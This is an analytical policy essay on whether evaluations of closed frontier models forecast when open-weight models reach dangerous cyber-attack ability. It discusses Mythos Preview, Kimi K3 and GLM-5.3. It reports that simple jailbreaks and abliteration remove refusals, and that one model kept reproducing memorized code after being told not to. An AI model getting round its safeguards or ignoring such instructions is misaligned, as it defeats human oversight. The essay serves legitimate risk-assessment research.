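Meta released the small open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but there is no sign that Meta trained the model to be more dangerous before rating those risks. Meta had explicitly ruled out such a test for Code World Model, an earlier open-weight programming model, assuming that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That may be true of most users, but a single expert could retrain a model and share the result.

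Meta came closer to opening one of its own closed models on 15 October 2026, when it published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights. According to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), Meta based it on the closed model Muse Spark 1.2 and added safety training for use outside its own services. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model met release criteria based on Meta's safety framework. Neither report mentions tests of a version fine-tuned for harm.

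Meta tested an earlier version of Muse Spark while it was closed, and its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives scores of 49.7 on a virology troubleshooting test and 87.3 on ProtocolQA. Wallace and colleagues put average expert accuracy at 22% on the original virology test and the ProtocolQA baseline at 54%. Meta may have used different versions of both tests, including the easier multiple-choice form of ProtocolQA, so the figures are not directly comparable. Muse Spark's scores are still high enough that the effect of domain training on the model would have been worth measuring before the release.

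Extra safety training does not replace testing a model as attackers could modify it, because users can remove that training. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at the university and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one. This shows how fragile refusals are, but not how much more capable each model could become with domain training.

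Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that the licence lets users fine-tune and redistribute it, subject to an acceptable-use policy. The article describes coding tests but no misuse tests. Amazon's safety framework requires the company to add safeguards when a model crosses a critical capability threshold. Testing only the unmodified version of an open-weight model may miss a threshold that the model could cross after fine-tuning, and by then Amazon can no longer add safeguards to every copy.

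There also appears to be no published full-effort test of a closed flagship. OpenAI makes versions of its closed models without refusals, and it used such a version of o3 in the gpt-oss study. It came closest to a full-effort test with o4-mini, a smaller closed model. METR reports that OpenAI first tried its malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini and showed reviewers the preliminary results and transcripts. In the published paper, the biology results for o4-mini come only from a version given anti-refusal training.

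## Claude Mythos Preview and the open-weight models that followed

Government testers have examined several closed flagship models, though less aggressively than OpenAI examined gpt-oss. AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview is a good case for checking whether such tests give useful warning. Anthropic announced this closed model on 7 April 2026 and restricted access so that trusted defenders could use it first. Other developers have since published the weights of several strong models, and outsiders have tested some of them on similar tasks.

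### The April and May evaluations

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. On expert-level short tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

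AISI told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it network access and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Performance was still improving at that limit, so more tokens would probably have helped. But the network had no active defenders, and the model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that range, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. In July, the British and US institutes reached almost the same conclusion about Kimi K3.

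A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a range no model had finished before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

The rise from three successes to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally capable, nine successes in 20 attempts would still split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version was stronger. AISI pointed out that its estimate of the closed frontier can change with a later version of the same model, so a forecast about "Mythos Preview" has to specify the version.

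This was at most the first of the four degrees of as-if-open testing, in which safeguards are off. The model attacked when AISI told it to, so refusals and filters did not stop it. Neither post mentions fine-tuning the model to hack, and AISI describes its agent software for the short tasks as simple. The results are therefore a lower limit on what someone with Mythos Preview's weights could have achieved.

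### What a forecast in April would have predicted

In April, AISI thought developers would probably build more models with these abilities. In May, it wrote that access to them "may diffuse over time". Anthropic also expected them to spread eventually, according to Fasano and colleagues. None of these statements includes a date, and no AISI official seems to have made a dated public forecast between April and June.

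Adding a measured lag to 7 April gives a dated forecast, but the answer depends on which lag one adds.

| Assumption | When the figures became available | Predicted match with the April version |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind | Published in July 2026 | 7 August to 7 November 2026 |
| They stay 6 to 10 months behind | Known inside AISI from tests in 2025 | 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027 |
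| They follow the old trend and do not repeat the Mythos jump | Published in June and July 2026 | March to June 2027 |

The forecast of August to November relies partly on hindsight. AISI measured the lag against closed models that predate Mythos Preview and did not claim it would hold for the jumps in April. An AISI official using the institute's figures in April would have expected a match about two or three months later.

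The last row adds Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend. That row applies if open-weight developers get no benefit from whatever caused the jump, while the first two apply if they make the same jump after the usual delay.

GPT-5.5 was early evidence against the last row, because it showed that Anthropic was not the only developer whose model could perform at Claude Mythos's level in cyber attack tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. If so, open-weight developers would gain much of it by catching up in general ability. But OpenAI is also a closed developer with large resources, so its success did not show that a smaller company could do the same.

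### Kimi K3's first success

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, apparently the first complete run by a model whose weights became public. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, 111 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and 11 days before the earliest predicted date in the table.

A first success is an easy standard to meet. A model with a 5% chance of completing the range has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. If testers gave four such models ten attempts each, the chance of at least one success would be 87%. The first success therefore tends to come earlier when testers try more models, even if none is reliable.

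It is harder to show that the two models are equally reliable. Kimi K3 succeeded once and the April version of Mythos Preview three times, but this does not prove that Kimi K3 was less able. If the two models were equally able, chance would still split four successes at least this unevenly more than half the time. Testers would need about 60 runs of each model to tell a 10% success rate from a 30% one with reasonable confidence.

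The average number of steps is more informative because it includes incomplete runs. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, only one more than Opus 4.6 and five fewer than Mythos Preview. By that measure, it had caught up with the best closed model of February but not with Mythos Preview, which was announced in April.

This difference matters more when the target network is guarded. An attacker who wants a 90% chance of at least one success needs 22 independent attempts at a success rate of 10%, seven at 30% and three at 60%. The extra attempts require little more than computing time on an unguarded network, but on a guarded one each failure may raise an alarm, and the attacker may not get 22 attempts.

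Kimi K3 was also much weaker at building exploits, and it did not achieve full code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. This would make sense if Moonshot had trained on outputs of closed models whose filters blocked working exploits, but that is speculation. One complete run on the range was a poor predictor of Kimi K3's ability on other cyber tasks.

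### GLM-5.3 and the match on exploits

GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview on exploits. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview built 56 complete exploits in 410 attempts (14%), and GLM-5.3 built 50 (12%). That difference is well within chance for samples of this size.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the ExploitBench result is right, open-weight models took 4.7 months to catch up on this skill, within the four-to-seven-month range. The forecast based on the old trend would have been at least six months too late.

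On a second Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. This supports the view that GLM-5.3 had passed the best closed models of February, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview.

Anthropic has an interest in making open-weight rivals look dangerous. The near tie with its April flagship partly offsets that interest, because it does not make Anthropic's models look better than its competitors'.

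A more serious concern is how Anthropic ran the ExploitBench test. In July, UK AISI and CAISI had measured an average of 49% for the leading US models. In June, Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* described Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, as only modestly better on cyber benchmarks, so progress between models probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 14% and 49%. Anthropic may have set tighter limits or counted successes differently. The two models in its test can still be compared with each other, but a small token budget, for example, might have hidden an advantage that Mythos Preview would show with a larger one.

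Epoch AI distinguishes two versions of Mythos Preview and considers the April version much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits. An open-weight model that matches GPT-5.5 may therefore not match Mythos Preview, although the two closed models did about equally well in AISI's first round of range tests.

Government tests of GLM-5.3 provide less direct evidence. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before the model's release was April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. This fits Anthropic's result, but the estimate is based on overall cyber ability, so it cannot show that GLM-5.3 had caught up on every kind of task.

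On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation, which found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at developing exploit code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This finding supports Z.ai's claim of a large improvement and comes from a body that does not compete with Z.ai. However, a comparison with GLM-5.2 cannot show whether GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview.

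Some of GLM-5.3's scores may also come from memorized code. The security company Irregular tested whether the model could find vulnerabilities in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. In another test, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular had told it not to.

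ExploitBench also uses published flaws, so memory could help there, and GLM-5.3's developer had several more months than Anthropic to collect material about them. Memories from the base model alone cannot explain the result, because GLM-5.2 has the same base and never achieved full code execution. New tests on unpublished flaws would best show how much of the tie with Mythos Preview reflects skill. In one Anthropic session, researchers working with GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. So the model can do more than recall old exploits, but one session with human help does not give a success rate to compare.

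### Long attacks remain unresolved

Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios from CyScenarioBench, its set of multi-stage attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had solved none of the challenges in Irregular's earlier test. In its successful runs, GLM-5.3 broke into protected services, opened alternative routes through the network and coordinated work across several machines.

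Closed models did much better. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, and another closed model completed 12 of 12. The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical, but the choice of scenarios alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. According to Pogorelec, closed models began making progress on these attacks with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights appeared. The lag seems longer on long attacks than on exploits, as AISI had already found with GLM-5.2.

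These figures do not include a direct comparison with Mythos Preview. A scenario also counts as complete after a single success, so GLM-5.3 may be less reliable than three out of 13 suggests.

GLM-5.3 appears to have no published result on The Last Ones, and AISI had apparently not published its planned fuller test of Kimi K3 by early December. Whether the forecast was right therefore depends on the standard used to judge it.

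| What the open-weight model has to match | First to do so | Weights published | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one complete run of The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 27 July | 3.6 months |
| A similar success rate on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3, in Anthropic's test | 28 August | 4.7 months |
| Reliability on The Last Ones | None shown | None | Unresolved after 8 months |
| Ability across short tasks, exploits and ranges | None shown | None | Unresolved after 8 months |

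The forecast of August to November was right about exploits but predicted the first complete run slightly too late. As far as published tests show, it has not come true for reliability or for ability across tasks. GLM-5.3 might complete the range as often as the April version of Mythos Preview did, but without a test nobody can put a date on a match.

If the newer version of Mythos Preview is the standard, the count should start later, in May, and adding four to seven months gives September to December. To match that version, an open-weight model would have to complete The Last Ones about six times in ten and Cooling Tower about three times in ten. No published open-weight result comes close.

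### Kimi K3.1 Pro and deliberate restraint

A forecast based on lag assumes that developers will try to match the closed frontier and publish the result. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced on 24 October, only partly fits that assumption. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the simulated reinforcement learning environments, but kept general programming skills. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

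Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The released model still did better than Kimi K3, even though Moonshot had removed much of the specialist training. This fits AISI's view that hacking ability partly comes with general progress.

The difference between the two versions also gives an idea of how much cyber capability someone could regain by fine-tuning the public weights on cyber tasks. An attacker with less data and computing power than Moonshot might recover only part of it. A skilled group using better methods might exceed 90.5%, since that was one version's score and not an upper limit.

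Moonshot may have had reasons besides safety. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The Indian Express reports that the draft was still open for comment, so it did not yet bind Moonshot. But a company planning a worldwide release had reason to take it into account.

Outsiders could not check these claims when Moonshot made them, as Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. They could once Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, three days before the end of the August-to-November window, but nobody seems to have independently tested the model's cyber abilities so far. Moonshot's own benchmark cannot show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview, because the company compared it only with other Moonshot models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in general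 ability that month, but that does not mean it was also the strongest at hacking.

### Safeguards and reported attacks

Anthropic's restrictions gave defenders some time with Mythos Preview before a model with a comparable ability to build exploits became public. According to Fasano and colleagues, participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive programme, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. These discoveries protect users only after maintainers fix the flaws and users install the updates.

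GLM-5.3 had weaker safeguards than Claude models. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic also edited GLM-5.3's weights to suppress refusals, a method known as abliteration. Kumari reports that the altered model refused less but could still do most of its normal tasks. Irregular's testers did not need such methods, because GLM-5.3 refused none of their offensive tasks.

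There is much less evidence about use in real attacks than about ability. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services to the US government, discusses several incidents. Two involved closed models: a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 and the July break-in at Hugging Face. In a third, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August, but Booz Allen does not name the model.

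Z.ai had not yet publicly released GLM-5.3's weights in mid-August, so the attackers could not have obtained them that way. They could have downloaded GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, or used a closed model or one of their own. The case is therefore not evidence either way about whether attackers were using open-weight models.

Public reports will probably undercount attacks with open-weight models, because no provider has logs of them. Investigators have to identify the model from traces left on the victim's network, if they can identify it at all.

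## What must hold for a closed-model test to forecast open-model risk

AISI's April results for Claude Mythos Preview turned out to be a fair guide to how well open-weight models could build exploits by the end of August. Published tests don't yet show the same for long attacks. Anyone who uses such a test as a forecast has to accept five premises:

1. The test finds the closed model's full ability in the dangerous domain.
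2. An open-weight model reaches that level after a roughly known lag.
3. The open-weight model has similar strengths in that domain, and not only a similar average.
4. The people who might misuse it can afford to run it.
5. The world in which they use it has not changed much since the test.

Errors in these premises can push the forecast in opposite directions. A weak test makes it underestimate the risk, but if the lag is longer or the hardware more expensive than assumed, the danger arrives later than forecast. A forecast can therefore be roughly right because two errors cancel.

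### When the owner opens the tested model

If a developer publishes the same weights that testers examined, the open model has the same capabilities as the tested one, and the lag depends only on when the developer releases it. The main remaining source of error is later improvement from fine-tuning and better tools, which can be large, as the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 on the same base model showed. The forecast is also less reliable if the developer retrains the model before release, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open.

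If another developer catches up instead, which is the case governments mostly need to forecast, every premise can fail.

### From past lags to a probability

Suppose open-weight developers match a new closed model after 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 months, and each lag is equally likely. The chance of a match by month six is 60%, because three of the five lags are six months or shorter. The chance is 20% by month four and 100% by month eight. These numbers are invented, and a real forecast should leave room for longer lags.

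The example also assumes that the closed model is an ordinary step forward. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its general index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a model 8 points above the trend is about seven months ahead of it. Open-weight developers might learn quickly how the leader made the jump, or they might take the full seven extra months to catch up. If the two are equally likely, half the probability moves to lags of 11 to 15 months.

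| Months after the closed release | Chance of a match, usual lags | Chance of a match, if a jump may add seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 60% | 30% |
| 8 | 100% | 50% |
| 12 | 100% | 70% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% |

The chance of a match by month six falls by half. The forecaster should also revise the estimate as time passes. If there is no match by the end of month six, the probability of the slow case rises from 50% to 71%, and the chance of a match in the next two months is 29%, compared with 100% if the usual lags were the only possibility.

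Past lags aren't enough to determine how likely the slow case is. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the time a follower will need to reach today's best models is more uncertain than a measured lag, because it depends on future computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

Open-weight developers caught up with two earlier jumps in closed models in less than nine months, on the benchmarks SemiAnalysis used, which is moderately reassuring for the forecaster. SemiAnalysis divided language models into three eras and measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each era. An updated DeepSeek-R1 caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2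 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Three eras are too few to support SemiAnalysis's conclusion that catch-up time halves with each era, and six months is more than half of 8.5.

Unequal computing power is a reason to expect longer lags in future. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (which makes the GLM models) combined. He thinks the gap between US and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

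For the forecast to hold, a developer that catches up must also choose to release its weights. Ho points out that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases in the spring of 2026 and that Meta had gone back and forth. If the companies that catch up keep their weights private, frontier capabilities can remain unavailable in open-weight models long after several developers have matched them.

### Incomplete tests and uneven strengths

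Testers have mostly examined closed flagship models with safeguards off but without the extra training that an attacker could give an open-weight model. With that training, an open-weight model may reach the tested level earlier than it otherwise would, so the forecast could put the risk at too late a date.

Models with similar average scores can also differ widely in particular skills. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind the US in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted this estimate with the arrival ten weeks later of Kimi K3, which rivalled the best closed models on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly did not test hacking, at which Kimi K3 was much weaker, so its release did not refute Amodei. A forecaster who inferred from Kimi K3's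 general performance that it was equally good at exploits would have dated the arrival of that skill in open-weight models about a month too early, since it came with the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August.

This uncertainty lowers the probabilities further. If an open model that matches a closed one in general capability has comparable hacking skill in seven cases out of ten, the 60% chance by month six falls to 42%. The 30% chance, which accounts for the possible jump, falls to 21%.

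### Evidence of distillation

Distillation could both shorten the lag between closed and open models and make their strengths less similar. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes it as an efficient way to transfer abilities from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". Companies routinely distill their own models, and the dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model against its terms of use.

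In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The requests concentrated on programming, reasoning and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

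The US government made the same charge. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. In September the NSA and two other US agencies published an advisory naming six Chinese companies. The agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also alleged that Moonshot had used 18 US models.

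Anthropic later added that Moonshot had secretly passed nearly 300,000 requests from Kimi's users to Claude through 5,380 fake accounts and trained on the answers. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* cites Bloomberg for this.

Most of the underlying data is private. When Kratsios made his accusation, researchers objected that he had published no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Mozilla's September report called the claim "asserted, and unshown", as Tom's Hardware noted. Some outside evidence came from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This is consistent with distillation, but a model can also pick up such phrases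 from Claude's answers on the web.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable 5's outputs only in the last weeks of training. It could have used outputs from older Claude models for much longer.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation against Moonshot and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The second point has some support. The US company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, whereas Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially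 in China. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked about a security firm's suggestion that GLM-5.2 was a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

### How much distillation helps

Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimates that distillation can give a developer the benefit of several times more computing power, but probably not ten times more. He calls the evidence patchy. One example is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

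If the February accusations are true, some of the companies took enough data to matter. According to Epoch AI, researchers distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Claude. If the other companies' exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, Moonshot took about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek about one billion. Distillation from Claude would therefore explain much less of DeepSeek's progress than of MiniMax's, unless DeepSeek had accounts that Anthropic missed.

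Distillation also transfers some skills better than others. A 7-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen, trained on R1's outputs, scored 95% as high as R1 on a mathematics test but only 69% as high on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions. Ho adds that distillation alone is unlikely to explain strong reasoning on varied tasks, which also requires developers to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning.

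Other observers estimate a smaller effect from distillation than the US agencies do. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that training on a frontier model's outputs provides a useful start but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* judges that distillation contributed to that model "at most to a relatively small degree". The advisory's word "core" describes how much the companies rely on distillation, and a large number of requests does not show how many points they gained from it. Ho's middle position fits the published evidence best.

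### Restricting access to the closed model

If distillation helps developers catch up faster, a developer that withholds its best model should gain time. Ho agrees that withholding would make it harder for poorer developers to keep up. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, mainly for independent companies, because large technology firms have plenty of their own data. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now good teachers too, and may be easier to distil from.

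Withholding a single closed model probably adds little to the lag, though GLM-5.3 is only a partial test of this. Only selected defenders could use Mythos Preview at first, so Z.ai could hardly have distilled it on a large scale. GLM-5.3 still matched it on one exploit-building test in under five months. But Z.ai could have learned from other closed models in that time, so we can't tell from this case what would happen if every leading developer withheld its best model.

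Filters could affect dangerous skills more than general ones. If they kept exploits out of Kimi K3's training data, as The Decoder suggests, distillation shortens the open model's lag in general capability more than its lag in cyber capability. Matching a closed model in general capability is then weaker evidence that the open model also matches it in cyber capability.

### Hardware and cost

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes and would barely fit on twenty H100s, a common data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) puts the price of an H100 at over $25,000, so twenty would cost more than $500,000 before any other equipment. The makers of vLLM, a program for running models, ask for at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300s.

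Renting the hardware is much cheaper than buying it. At an assumed $2 an hour per processor, the 64 processors in Mozilla's setup would cost about $3,100 a day. Most individuals therefore couldn't run this setup, but a criminal group with money and technical skill could.

Users can also pay a company to host an open-weight model. Fortune reported that in July 2026 a million output tokens cost $15 with Kimi K3, $4.40 with GLM-5.2 and $0.87 with DeepSeek V4, compared with $50 with Claude Fable. But a host can keep logs and ban accounts, so an attacker who uses a hosted model gives up much of the privacy that open weights offer.

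The relevant date is later for someone with a single gaming card. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared models small enough to run on Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, with the best models of any kind. The small models matched the frontier of six to 12 months earlier. For example, a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, just above the 52 of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, though it scored 71% on GPQA Diamond to o1's 75%. Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be longer.

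Those six to 12 months count from the closed model's release, so a forecaster should not add them to the open-weight lag. The finding is also more than a year old, and the best open-weight models have since become far too large for such cards. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share the same base, which has 753 billion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, it needs about 377 gigabytes of memory, almost 12 times the RTX 5090's 32.

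In the summer 2026 talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman forecast that one such card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from December 2025, so the forecast implies a delay of about two years. It is one practitioner's guess, but it suggests that Epoch's limit of a year may no longer hold.

Cost delays wider use of a given ability, but not for long, because prices fall quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of the same level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

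### A world that changes in the meantime

In six months, software makers can fix many of the flaws used in a test. But a model's skill at exploiting flaws carries over to new ones. GLM-5.3, for example, built working attacks on Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users.

Attackers also need time to put an open model to use. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that within days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its refusals. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that many AI-made exploits and malicious programs in real use were still poor because most attackers lacked the skill to use the models well. Harm may therefore come well after an open model matches a closed one, and may then rise quickly once someone sells a tool that needs little skill.

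The warning's usefulness depends on how quickly its recipient can act. Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told The Next Web that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can. Even an accurate six-month warning may be too short for a hospital.

### Testing the closed model or the open one

Closed-model tests can give much earlier warning than tests of open-weight models. In April 2026, testers had no open-weight model that could build exploits as well as Mythos Preview. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 only after the model's weights were released, so a government that waited for direct tests would have learned of the danger too late for anyone to recall the weights. Testers who see a closed model before its launch could gain still more time. GPT-4, for example, finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to SemiAnalysis.

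The warning can help even if its date is inexact. Faster software updates and better backups are useful whether an open model matches the closed one in month 4 or month 12, and they also protect against people who misuse closed models. A false alarm does far more harm if the government responds by restricting open-weight releases, so that decision needs stronger evidence.

Testing an open-weight model directly avoids having to assume how far it lags closed models or that it has similar strengths. No test of a closed model could have shown that Kimi K3 would be strong in general and weak at exploits. CAISI had to run GLM-5.2 to establish that it was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still well behind the strongest US models. Testers who have the weights can also fine-tune the model as an attacker would, without the developer's permission. Defenders can use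 the results to anticipate attacks even after the model is released, but the results can stop a release only if the developer shares the weights with testers first.

Testing an open-weight model directly gives better evidence of its risk than forecasting from a closed model. US policy has so far concentrated on closed models. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models, but The Next Web reports that it does not appear to cover open ones.
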